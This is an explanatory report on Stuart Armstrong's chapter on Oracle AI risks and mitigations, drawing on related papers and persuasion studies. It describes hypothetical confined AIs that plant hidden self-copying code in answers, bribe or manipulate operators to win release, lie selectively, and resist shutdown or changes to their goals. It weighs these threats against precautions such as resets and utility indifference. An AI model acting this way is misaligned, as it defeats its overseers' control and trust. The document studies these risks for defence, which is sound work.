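# Stuart Armstrong's "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" (2013)

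## What is an Oracle AI, and what does Armstrong's chapter argue?

An Oracle AI (OAI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose builders confine it so that its answers to questions are meant to be its only effect on the world. People decide what to do with those answers. The idea belongs to a long debate about how humans could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and it is appealing because a machine that can only answer questions seems able to do little damage. Stuart Armstrong (2013) examined that appeal in a thirteen-page book chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, and found it only partly justified. The chapter's full text was not available, so this report relies on the abstract for the chapter's claims and takes finer detail from a longer paper that Armstrong wrote with two colleagues in 2012.

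### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a web forum that hosted much of the early debate. The word can confuse newcomers because it has an older use in the theory of computation. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines that kind of oracle as a black box that instantly solves a mathematical problem, possibly one that no computer could solve. Bostrom's oracle is a machine that somebody might one day build, and it takes questions in ordinary language.

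Bostrom contrasts the oracle with the genie, which carries out commands, and the sovereign, which pursues its own goals in the world without waiting for commands. An oracle asked how to stop an epidemic would write a plan that a health ministry could follow or reject. A genie told to stop the epidemic would make and distribute the vaccine itself, then wait for its next command. A sovereign with a standing goal of human health would have started work before anyone asked. Armstrong makes only one distinction, between the Oracle and a "general AI", an AI of broad ability that is free to act in the world. Both the genie and the sovereign are general AIs in this sense.

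The definition combines a purpose, answering questions, with confinement, which people in this field call "boxing". According to Arbital, writers often assume an Oracle is boxed, and some treat the two subjects as one. But a system can have either feature without the other. A system built only to answer questions might run on an open network. More troubling, a boxed system might have a quite different goal and answer questions only because it has no other outlet. Armstrong's phrase in the abstract, "confined AIs that can only answer questions", fits that second system too. The phrase describes what the machine can do but not what it is trying to achieve, and most of the difficulty comes from that omission.

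Oracles also vary in breadth. Arbital describes a narrow one that would only report whether a given theorem has a proof in set theory. Such a system might be safe, but its proponents cannot see how to use it to save the world. Armstrong is concerned with broad Oracles, which would be worth building because they could advise on medicine or economics.

### Why a capable machine with a bad goal is dangerous

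The chapter's concerns apply mainly to a superintelligent Oracle, one much better than humans at achieving goals in nearly all fields. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals and doesn't imply wisdom or good will.

Writers on the subject usually describe such a machine's goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Because the AI does not know for certain what its actions will lead to, it calculates the expected utility of each available action *a* by multiplying the utility *U(o)* of each outcome *o* by the probability of *o* given *a*, then adding up the results.

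EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. This is an idealisation, and a real system may have nothing so tidy inside it, but it makes clear that anything the designers left out of *U* has no weight in the sum.

The standard illustration, also Bostrom's, is an AI whose utility function counts paperclips. Suppose that running its factory as intended yields a guaranteed thousand clips, while seizing all the steel in the region has a one in a hundred chance of yielding a billion. The expected values are one thousand and ten million clips, so the AI tries to seize the steel. Its calculation leaves out the people who needed that steel, though it bears them no malice.

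A weak machine with this goal is a nuisance, but its owners can unplug it. A strong one may be able to stop them, and it has a reason to, because being unplugged would mean fewer paperclips. A mistake in the goal therefore becomes more harmful and harder to correct as the machine becomes more capable, and writing down a goal without mistakes has proved very hard.

### The argument of the chapter

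Armstrong starts from the modest premise that there is "no strong reason" to think human-level intelligence is an upper limit for AI, if AI gets that far. He gives no date or forecast. The premise only shifts the burden of proof to anyone whose plans assume that machines will stop at our level.

Armstrong then argues that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future, and would direct it according to goals or motivations that may be flawed. One of several responses is to confine the system to answering questions. But he writes in the abstract that "even Oracles are not particularly safe", because their users remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering (getting people to do what one wants by working on their beliefs, wishes or weaknesses) and dependence on the machine. Confinement leaves the Oracle only its answers as a way to affect the world, but those answers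 can influence people who are free to act.

But Armstrong concludes that Oracles are "still strictly safer than general AIs" and that their builders can add many more layers of precaution. The rest of the chapter covers the strengths and weaknesses of these precautions.

The thesis is a comparison, so someone can accept every step of the argument and still think that nobody should build an Oracle. The argument also gives a reason to work on the details of the precautions. In the abstract of the talk that the chapter grew from, listed in PT-AI's *Program* (2011), Armstrong said that these details attracted him because people can criticise and improve precautions for a boxed machine one at a time, finding the holes and filling them. He saw this as a middle way between assuming that no precautions are necessary and insisting on a complete formal solution before anyone designs an AI.

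### From a talk in Thessaloniki to a book

Armstrong gave the talk at the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference, which the philosopher Vincent Müller organised at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. He spoke at 12:30 on the second day, in a half-hour slot that included discussion. Anders Sandberg, his colleague and soon his co-author, chaired the session.

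Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded and that studied very large-scale risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. The institute listed Armstrong's chapter among its publications. The institute's concerns were not yet mainstream philosophy. Most of the 52 speakers in Thessaloniki discussed other matters, such as whether thinking is a kind of computation and what part the body plays in it. But in his report on the meeting, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October*, Müller (2011) observed "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Bostrom was among the invited speakers, and an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology helped sponsor PT-AI.

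The contributed papers, including Armstrong's, appeared in the book *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Müller (2012) explains in his introduction that reviewers judged each contribution twice, first as a long abstract without the author's name and then as a full paper. Armstrong's chapter is on pages 335 to 347, in a part headed "Ethics and Society" that also includes two chapters by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the safety of advanced AI. Springer put the book online on 23 August 2012 and issued the hardcover a day later with a 2013 copyright, so some references date the chapter to 2012 and others to 2013.

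### The chapter and its longer companion

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the paper that readers most often meet alongside the chapter, and they sometimes confuse the two. It appeared in *Minds and Machines* and, at 26 pages, is twice as long as the chapter. The journal also published a special issue of invited papers from Thessaloniki, but this paper came out in a later issue. The journal accepted it on 24 May 2012, eight days after the date on Müller's introduction to the book, so the two texts were in preparation at the same time and neither is a considered revision of the other.

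The chapter and the paper clearly share a source. Their abstracts and that of the Thessaloniki talk all open with the same two sentences, on the lack of a ceiling at human level and the power of a system with flawed goals. The paper also keeps most of the talk's title, but changes "a dangerous Oracle AI" to "an Oracle AI". The chapter and the paper overlap heavily. Going by its abstract, the chapter covers the risks to users and the precautions against them. The paper discusses the precautions at greater length, and also addresses the more basic questions of what sort of machine an Oracle would be and what it would mean for one to answer well.

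The three abstracts differ on how much safer an Oracle is than other AI. In the talk's abstract, Armstrong wrote that under "certain not unreasonable assumptions" an Oracle is "barely more secure than an unrestricted AI". These assumptions concern the nature of general and human intelligence and the range of possible minds. According to the abstract of *Thinking inside the box*, an Oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". The chapter's abstract describes Oracles as "strictly safer".

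Some of these differences are only in emphasis. An Oracle could be strictly safer than a general AI by a tiny margin, so "barely" and "strictly" are compatible. The paper's conclusion is also closer to the chapter than the paper's abstract is, since it too treats the Oracle's safety problems as strictly simpler than those of a general AI. But one difference looks real. In the talk's abstract, Armstrong allowed that an Oracle could be considerably *less* secure than an unrestricted AI if the box made its keepers overconfident. This is hard to reconcile with "strictly safer" unless the comparison covers only the machines and ignores the carelessness of the people around them. It is unclear from the chapter's abstract which comparison Armstrong meant.

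### What the machine is like, and why a good answer is hard to define

Discussing precautions requires some picture of the Oracle, so *Thinking inside the box* makes three assumptions about it. The Oracle runs in a single physical location. Its operators can easily reset it to an earlier state. Its background information about the world is in a separate store, which the Oracle can read but not alter, and which the operators can detach.

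Each assumption helps the operators control the Oracle. A single location lets them confine it physically, which they could not do with a program spread across thousands of machines. Resetting means that the Oracle need not carry anything over from one conversation to the next, and that operators can ask it the same question again under changed conditions. The detachable store lets them choose what it knows when it answers. This third assumption is probably the hardest to meet with current AI, because a neural network trained on text holds its knowledge and its skill in the same numbers, and nobody can simply remove the part that knows about, say, human psychology.

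Even if all three assumptions hold and the designers can give the Oracle any utility function they like, they still have to choose one. The natural candidate is "give the most accurate answer", but the most accurate answer can be impossible to read. For a question about how a certain tax cut would affect the economy, it would be a table of probabilities too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. So the designers must give up some accuracy to get answers that people can understand.

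But then the utility function has to contain a definition of what people can understand. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider this a formidable task, because the designers would have to encode human failings and biases without a firm definition of "understand" to start from. Even if the designers succeeded, the three argue, the machine could act like an obfuscating bureaucrat or a skilled public relations consultant, who can give a listener a false picture using only true, intelligible statements. The questioner wants a useful answer, and nobody has a general definition of "useful" either.

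The Oracle was attractive because its designers would not have to write all of human values into a machine. This does save some work, since an Oracle's goal can be about answers and need not cover everything that might happen to the world. But the designers would still have to specify some of those values to define "understandable" and "useful" answers. In the abstract of his talk, published by PT-AI, Armstrong described the general difficulty: it may be easy to check that an Oracle is following a particular utility function, but much harder to be sure that this function leads to what we need. The people checking would have to foresee how a superintelligent machine will interpret its instructions, without being superintelligent themselves.

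## How could a machine that only answers questions harm its users?

The abstract of Armstrong's chapter lists traps, social engineering and dependence as the dangers to an Oracle's users. It doesn't explain them, but related papers make their meaning fairly clear. An Oracle needs an aim of its own and some cunning to set a deliberate trap, but people can become dependent on one that has neither.

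### Traps

A trap is an answer that does something its user doesn't know about. Suppose an electricity company asks an Oracle for software to balance its grid, and gets two hundred thousand lines of code. The engineers test the code for months. It works and saves money, so they install it. But one routine, which runs only under conditions that never came up in testing, copies the Oracle's own program onto outside computers. By installing the code, the engineers have given the Oracle a way out of its box.

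An Oracle could hide a trap in an answer that is much easier to use than to check. Some answers are easy to check. If an Oracle names two numbers that multiply to give a third, users can confirm it with a pocket calculator. But people would want a superintelligent Oracle mainly for things they could not have worked out themselves, and a new drug or a large program can pass every test its users think of and still cause harm later. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that answers that are difficult to verify could let an Oracle carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge. It also warns that a larger AI system might manipulate the user by exploiting flaws in how narrow Oracles, such as programs that only do algebra, are built, so a trap could come through a tool that has no aims.

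Checking each answer separately may not be enough either. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an Oracle could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous in combination. One answer might recommend a particular chip for the grid's controllers, and another, a year later, might recommend a way to network them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think most Oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world. Even a harmless-looking goal can give an Oracle this motive. An Oracle that earns points for accurate forecasts could earn more by controlling the events it forecasts, or the computer that keeps the score. In the paper's simplest model, the Oracle chooses from a list of possible answers. At least one answer eventually leads to its release, which brings the highest possible reward, so an Oracle that maximises reward picks that answer.

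"Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" deliberately assumes a hostile Oracle. Armstrong could not estimate how capable such machines will become or how easily people can be manipulated, so he assumed the worst and looked for designs that would still be safe in that case. The model therefore describes what an Oracle would do if it wanted to escape, but does not estimate how likely a real one is to want that.

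### Predictions and problems

An answer can also do harm that neither the Oracle nor the user intended, and the form of the question matters. *Thinking inside the box* distinguishes predictions ("what would happen if"), where the user names an action and the Oracle works out the consequences, from problems ("how can we achieve"), where the user names the desired result and the Oracle chooses the action. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think posing problems is more dangerous.

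Suppose a health minister asks an Oracle how to halve hospital waiting lists within a year. Hiring surgeons might work, but so might forbidding family doctors to refer anyone, or charging fees that keep poor patients away. An Oracle that looks for the plan most certain to hit the target has no reason to prefer hiring surgeons unless the question, or its own utility function, covers everything else the minister cares about. Nobody knows how to write all of that down, just as nobody knows how to fully specify the Oracle's own goal. The minister would spot a ban on referrals, but might miss the harm in a forty-step plan if it came from the way step nine interacts with step thirty.

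Asking a hostile Oracle to solve problems also gives it more room to pursue its own ends. If many plans would shorten the lists, it can propose one that also serves those ends, and the plan will still work as promised. If the minister's staff write the plan themselves and ask only about its consequences, the Oracle can still mislead them, but it can't add a step to the plan.

The distinction between predictions and problems is useful but imperfect. A user can phrase a problem as a prediction by asking what would happen if the ministry followed the best available plan, but answering still requires finding that plan. Predictions can also cause trouble themselves, since publishing a forecast can help make it come true.

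### Social engineering and the AI-box game

Besides hiding a trap in an answer, an Oracle could use social engineering to manipulate the person reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery. Bribery need not involve lying. For example, an Oracle that has learned about an operator's sick daughter could remark, while answering a question about crop yields, that it could probably find a treatment if it had access to the medical databases. The operator would then have to weigh helping his daughter against a risk he has only read about.

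A game provides some evidence that people give way in such situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, played a confined AI in a series of text conversations. The other player, the gatekeeper, could win simply by keeping the AI confined for the agreed time, which was at least two hours. Yudkowsky chose opponents who said beforehand that they couldn't imagine giving in, but some of them did. *Thinking inside the box* uses these role-plays to support the claim that confinement can fail through conversation alone. A superintelligence should be able to talk a gatekeeper into opening the box more easily than a human can.

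The sessions are very weak evidence for anything beyond that. Yudkowsky says he played five games and won three, but he kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost, or whether it would have persuaded anyone else. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the players' success rate surprising, but they also call the sessions "informal experiments". The gatekeepers knew that there was no real AI and that they would lose a bet at most by releasing it. A real operator would have far more reason to refuse, though a real Oracle would also have real things to offer. The games show that some people who are sure they can't be persuaded are wrong, but not how many.

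### How persuasive are present systems?

Much better evidence about machine persuasion now exists, though it concerns political opinions rather than persuading someone to let an AI out of its box. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. When the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

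Tailoring the argument to what was known about the participant added less than half a point to these models' persuasiveness. People who worry about social engineering usually imagine this method, in which a machine studies its victim and finds a weak point. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 of a point for each additional claim. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for an Oracle, because its whole job is to supply information. A user can't tell from the look of an answer full of facts whether its purpose is to inform or to persuade, and few users will check twenty-five claims in one conversation.

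*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for a rematch, this time with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

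| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The AI wrote almost 300 words at a time, nearly instantly. But when the researchers made it write like a person, with about 51 words per message and a delay of a minute and a half before each, it exactly tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come more from how much it can say than from any special insight into the listener. The advantage extended to behaviour too. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

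These results make Armstrong's worry more plausible, but shifting opinions on public policy by ten or so points is far less than persuading a trained operator to break the one rule of the job, and the participants had no strong reason to resist. But the researchers measured the effect of single conversations of roughly ten or fifteen minutes, and an operator might talk to an Oracle every day for years. It is uncertain how the effect would grow with intelligence. The 2025 experiments suggested that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points, and that how developers refine a model after its main training matters more.

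The experiments also differ from the chapter in motive, because researchers told the models which positions to argue for. Training can also reward persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the researchers sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, and it made a small one as persuasive as a much larger commercial system.

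A developer could also make a system persuasive by accident. A company that rewards its system for answers that users like may end up with one that flatters them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a present-day example in news aggregators, which have no plan for their readers. They call these programs "very weak manipulative Oracles" because they feed people stories that reinforce their existing views.

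The Oracle in the escape story decides on its own to influence its keepers because their compliance would serve its goal. Neither set of experiments tested whether any model does this, but they show that machines already have some of the means to do it. The claim that an Oracle would have the motive still rests on the argument about goals and control, which a reader can doubt while accepting every figure in the table.

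### Dependence

Users can become dependent on an oracle that has no such motive. People once travelled for days to ask the oracle at Delphi a question, and they had to interpret the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with chatbots, which are always available and give specific, confident answers to anyone who types a sentence. It argues that people benefited from the older practice largely by framing the question and noticing their own reaction to the reply. Someone who flips a coin to choose between two job offers, and feels disappointed by the result, has learned which job she wanted. If a chatbot recommends a job and gives reasons, she may skip that step.

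Cheng and colleagues measured how often people hand over judgement in this way. They count a request as "oracle" use if it asks the AI to interpret someone's behaviour, make a moral judgement, take a decision or write a personal message. Asking for considerations, options, edits or a good place to start doesn't count. For example, "should I leave my husband?" is oracle use, but "what do couples in our position usually try first?" is not. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, oracle use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. These people underestimated their oracle use. Many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis, and said they meant to do less of it.

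The AI's behaviour also matters. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a study of sycophantic chatbots, which agree too readily with the user. They found that models biased towards a particular perspective led people to ask more oracle questions. A system's design can therefore encourage dependence, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

The researchers record who makes the judgement, not whether users are harmed, and they say they did not directly measure the effects on people's autonomy, competence or relationships. Only 52 people donated their chat histories, and people willing to do that may not be typical. Asking for more advice could also be sensible if the advice has improved. But users' satisfaction can't show whether they are being harmed, because dependence may feel like help. Cheng and colleagues cite a large analysis of real conversations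 in which people sometimes rated exchanges more highly when the AI took decisions out of their hands, for example by writing a delicate personal message for them word for word.

An Oracle could harm its users even if its answers were perfect. For example, finance ministries might consult an Oracle whose economic advice is always true and well meant. Each decision to rely on it would be reasonable at the time, but over thirty years the ministries might gradually stop training people to build economic models, because the models are always worse than the Oracle. If the Oracle then broke down, or someone altered it, the ministries couldn't do the work themselves, and they might not even notice that the answers had become bad.

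Dependence on an Oracle would make traps harder to find and persuasion harder to resist, even if it did no damage on its own. People already depend on reliable sources such as surgeons and maps, and they benefit from this division of labour. But patients can rely on a surgeon partly because other surgeons can judge the work, and a superintelligent Oracle would have no human peers. The nearest thing to a check on it would be the skills that people stop using as they come to depend on it.

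The comparison with surgeons also fails for questions whose answers depend on the values of the person asking. An Oracle could accurately describe what would follow from a divorce or a change of career, but it could not determine which future someone ought to want. A person who always asks may also get less practice at deciding. Cheng and colleagues warn that if millions of people put such questions to the same few systems, their choices may grow more alike, and the companies that run the systems will gain unusual influence over what people value.

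### The people around the Oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were concerned about the people who control an Oracle as well as about the machine. A government whose Oracle could reliably predict how a rival's army would respond to an attack, or which of ten weapon designs would work, would gain enormous power, even if the Oracle stayed in its box and wanted nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a smaller-scale version of this worry in their 2026 persuasion study. They suggest that political and commercial contests could come to depend on who has access to the most capable AI, so that a campaign with better AI might beat rivals who have a stronger case.

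*Thinking inside the box* also considers ambition, rivalry between projects and human error, which tend to work together. Asking for a plan is riskier than asking for a forecast, but an ambitious owner will drift towards it because a method for cornering a market is worth more than a forecast of its price. Precautions take time, so a team that believes a competitor is a month behind has a reason to skip some, and so does the competitor. Tired people in a hurry then make mistakes, and a hostile Oracle may need only one, such as an engineer connecting the wrong cable. A well-designed box can allow for some of these mistakes, but it can't prevent its owner from misusing a correct answer.

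## Which precautions are proposed, and how much does each achieve?

Confinement is only the first precaution. Armstrong doesn't name the extra layers in his abstract, but *Thinking inside the box* describes them. Some limit what an Oracle can do, learn or transmit (capability control), and others shape its goals so that they don't lead it to do harm (motivational control). The operators also have to ask sensible questions and find a way to check the answers.

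### Limiting what the Oracle can do, learn and transmit

The simplest form of capability control is physical isolation. The operators keep the Oracle on a machine in a guarded room, with no network connection or robot arms. This works whatever the Oracle's goals are, since an engineer can leave out a network card without understanding them. But physical barriers don't make the Oracle's answers any safer, and they depend on the people who guard and maintain them.

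The operators can also limit what the Oracle knows by detaching part of its background information. An Oracle that designs alloys has no obvious need for a library of psychology, and without one it should be worse at manipulating people. It would probably also be worse at explaining things to them, because it would know too little about people to judge what they will understand.

Another precaution is to keep the answers short. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* gives the example of an Oracle that may only answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose the designers also allow "undetermined", for questions with no clear answer. The information in a reply depends on how many replies were possible, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. So each reply carries at most

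log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

and twenty replies carry about 32 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store four letters of plain text. That is far too little for a hidden program or an eloquent plea for freedom.

Restricting an Oracle to short answers from a fixed list limits how much information it can send, but it could still do harm. Twenty replies with three options each can form about 3.5 billion different sequences, enough to single out one person from nearly half the world's population. Even a single reply may be dangerous. If a medicines regulator asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, a false "yes" could injure thousands of children. The harm depends on what people do with the reply, however few options the Oracle had. Short answers therefore give good protection against hidden messages but almost none against false answers. They also make an Oracle less useful, because users have to think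 of the options themselves and a bare "yes" comes with no reasoning to check. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) returned to short lists of permitted answers with the low-bandwidth Oracle.

Operators can also reset the Oracle to a saved state after each question. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, the purpose is to prevent long-term social engineering. An Oracle that forgets every conversation can't spend weeks being helpful before asking for something. Resetting also makes short answers safer. An Oracle with a continuous memory can spread a 32-bit message over twenty replies, but a reset Oracle has no record of which parts it has already sent.

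The operators still remember earlier sessions, though, so their later questions may reveal what the Oracle told them, and their trust in it can grow over the years. The reset Oracle also starts each session with the same goals, so its answers could push in the same direction even without memory of earlier sessions. In *AI safety*, a later set of slides, Armstrong put "no acausal trade" next to resetting in his notes on one Oracle design. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that never communicate, where each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Successive copies of one Oracle would be unusually well placed to predict each other.

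### Choosing what to ask

*Thinking inside the box* favours asking the Oracle specific questions whose answers people can check and, if necessary, reverse. It contrasts designing a better bulldozer with redesigning the world economy. Engineers can study the bulldozer's drawings, calculate the load on the blade and drive a prototype around an empty field. If the prototype tips over, they lose only one bulldozer. Nobody can test a plan for the world economy on a separate economy first. Its effects would take decades to appear and would be mixed with the effects of other events, and by then the old institutions might no longer exist.

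In his slides, Armstrong warned that "lying is default" and listed checkable multiple-choice questions among those that are safe to ask. One of his examples is picking a stock from a numbered list of a thousand companies. The answer contains at most about ten bits of information, and investors can later check how the share price moved. If the advice was bad, they lose the money they invested.

This precaution takes almost no effort, and it works even if the designers have completely misunderstood the Oracle. Its weakness is that people tend to need the least help with the safest questions. Engineers can already design good bulldozers, for example, while a government that has spent a fortune on a superintelligent adviser will want to consult it about the economy. Modest questions can also add up to an ambitious plan, like the ones about chips and networks for the electricity grid.

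### Rules and rewards

A hostile Oracle would remain hostile under all of these precautions and will keep looking for ways around them. Motivational control tries to remove its reason for doing so.

Designers could give the Oracle rules, such as "never deceive a user", but they would have to define deception in terms a machine can apply. If they define it as making false statements, the Oracle can still mislead people with true ones. If they also ban leaving out relevant facts, it can include them all in an answer of ten thousand pages. Each correction closes only a gap that somebody has noticed, and the designers need to find them all.

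Reward training does not need a definition. Trainers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and the machine learns what the good ones have in common. But the same rewards can fit several goals. Answers chosen to be correct and answers chosen to be judged correct by the trainers receive the same rewards whenever the trainers judge correctly. When the trainers make a mistake, answers chosen for the second goal receive more. Training may therefore slightly favour the wrong goal, and the difference between the two goals would show most on questions too hard for the trainers.

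### Utility indifference

Utility indifference leaves the AI's goals mostly unchanged but adjusts its utility function so that the AI gains nothing from making one chosen event more or less likely.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the method with the example of an AI next to explosives. A guard keeps a finger on the detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. An AI that loses utility by being destroyed has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard. An AI that is indifferent to the explosion would have no such reason, and taking control would complicate its plans and add ways for them to fail, so it would probably leave the detonator alone.

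The designers could try to get this result by giving destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion. But to do that they would have to know what utility the AI gives to rebellion, and if they knew that, they could simply set it to zero. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to understand the AI's goals. They pick a random event *X* with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and arrange for the explosives to depend on it. Then they group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to *X*. In each group *E*, the worlds where *X* = 1 form *E*₁ and the worlds where *X* = 0 form *E*₀. Writing *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) for the expected utility in each part, they replace the original utility *u* of every world in *E*₁ with

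*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

and change nothing else. The expected value of *v* in *E*₁ is *U*(*E*₁) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀), which is just *U*(*E*₀). The AI now expects the same utility whichever way *X* turns out, so it has no reason to interfere with the odds.

In the discussion of his forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong applied this idea to an Oracle. Each answer passes through a device that has a tiny random chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. The chosen event is now whether people read the answer. For an answer *a*, the designers add the following amount to the Oracle's utility whenever the answer is read:

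E(*U* | unread, *a*) − E(*U* | read, *a*)

Suppose an honest answer is worth 10 to the Oracle whether or not anyone reads it. A manipulative answer is worth 14 if people read it, because they then do something the Oracle wants, but only 9 if the device erases it.

| Answer | Worth if read | Worth if unread | Correction when read | Corrected worth if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
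| Manipulative | 14 | 9 | −5 | 9 |

The device almost never erases an answer, so an uncorrected Oracle values a manipulative answer at 14 and an honest one at 10, and it manipulates its readers. The corrected Oracle values the manipulative answer at only 9, so it answers honestly. It behaves as if nobody will read its answer, although somebody nearly always does. The designers can make the chance of erasure as small as they like, so users lose hardly any answers.

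The designers have to calculate the correction separately for each answer. If they used a single average, every answer that people read would gain or lose the same amount, and the manipulative one would stay four points ahead. The formal version therefore compares only worlds with the same history, which includes the answer because the Oracle chooses it before the device acts.

Armstrong gave another example of what goes wrong without this condition. An AI values survival at 2, and values destruction at 2 if it has a backup copy and 0 if it doesn't. If there is a 50% chance of a backup, destruction is worth 1 on average, so a crude correction makes the averages equal by adding 1 to the value of every world where the AI is destroyed. But if the AI then discovers that it has no backup, destruction is worth 1 and survival 2, so it again has a reason to protect itself.

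For the random event, Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss, because its probability stays fixed and the AI can't work out the result in advance. If the AI did become certain that *X* = 0 was impossible, the correction would depend on the expected utility of worlds it considered impossible. Calculating that means dividing zero by zero, and the program might fail in unplanned ways.

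Some readers of the post objected that Armstrong's correction assumes the designers know the AI's utility function. One argued that if they know it, they can inspect it and don't need a correction, and if they don't, they can't correct it. Armstrong replied that having a utility function is very different from knowing whether its results would be good. A short formula can have consequences that nobody foresees, and the correction needs only the formula. This seems right, but it doesn't answer a harder objection from another reader, that an AI's goals may not be a separate piece of code. They may be spread across the whole system, leaving the designers nothing to attach a correction to. Current language models are much closer to this description than to Armstrong's, so there is no obvious way to apply the method to them.

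Even with a suitable utility function, somebody has to sort the possible worlds into groups with identical histories. Armstrong thought people were unlikely to manage this. The AI would be much better at it, but asking it to is potentially dangerous. He proved that the sorting can start out rough. An AI that can't yet tell two histories apart can correct them together and separate them later without spoiling the earlier result. People can also use a simplified version of the utility function, if they have one, to check that the two expected values still match.

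An AI that rewrites its own program might drop the correction. Armstrong expected that it would usually have no reason to, and that designers could make removal hard to hide by keeping the correction in one easily inspected place. But he admitted that this was not guaranteed, since another agent might, for example, threaten to destroy any AI that had the correction. The AI could also keep the correction but undermine its purpose by placing a higher value on rebellion in situations where the random event never happens.

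The method is also less effective at making the Oracle honest than the table suggests. In the table, the Oracle chooses the honest answer because that answer is worth more to it when nobody reads it. This requires something that gives unread honest answers a higher value, such as an automatic score for accuracy. If an Oracle cares only about what its readers do, all its unread answers are worth the same to it, and the correction gives it no reason to prefer a true one. Armstrong's later counterfactual Oracle solves this problem by rewarding only answers that go unread.

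Indifference to one event also leaves the Oracle's other interests intact. A reader of the forum post pointed out that an AI that ignored the explosives would still worry about every other way of shutting it down, so it would seem cooperative until it was strong enough to survive them all. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, though he thought the AI might deal with the other threats first, which would give people some time. He considered the Oracle a better use of the idea. In the slides, he also used a similar correction for changing an AI's goals. When operators replace its utility function, the correction compensates the AI for what it expects to lose, so it has no reason to resist the change.

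### Checking the answers

The operators can test some of the Oracle's answers, whatever its motives. Suppose they pick 1,000 answers at random, check each one thoroughly and find no errors. If the Oracle's true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

An error rate just under 0.3% would be good for most machines, but it still allows nearly 3,000 false answers in a million, and the test doesn't show which ones. Unlike an ordinary faulty machine, a hostile Oracle might answer honestly almost all the time and lie only when a lie would help it most. To lower the limit on the error rate to one in a million, the operators would have to verify about three million answers without finding an error. The calculation also assumes that they can verify any answer they happen to pick, however difficult.

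Random checks can deter lies as well as detect them, provided that the Oracle can't predict which answers the operators will check. Suppose they check one answer in a hundred and penalise the Oracle for each lie they find. A lie then has a 99% chance of success, so the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain to deter lying. Designers might be able to set a large enough penalty when the gain is small. But an Oracle that expects a lie to free it may also expect to escape the penalty.

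The operators could instead put the same question to several Oracles and compare the answers. If two Oracles each give a wrong answer one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in ten thousand questions. Disagreement shows that at least one Oracle is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The comparison might also encourage honesty, because the truth is an obvious answer for the Oracles to agree on, and they would have trouble agreeing on a lie if they can't communicate.

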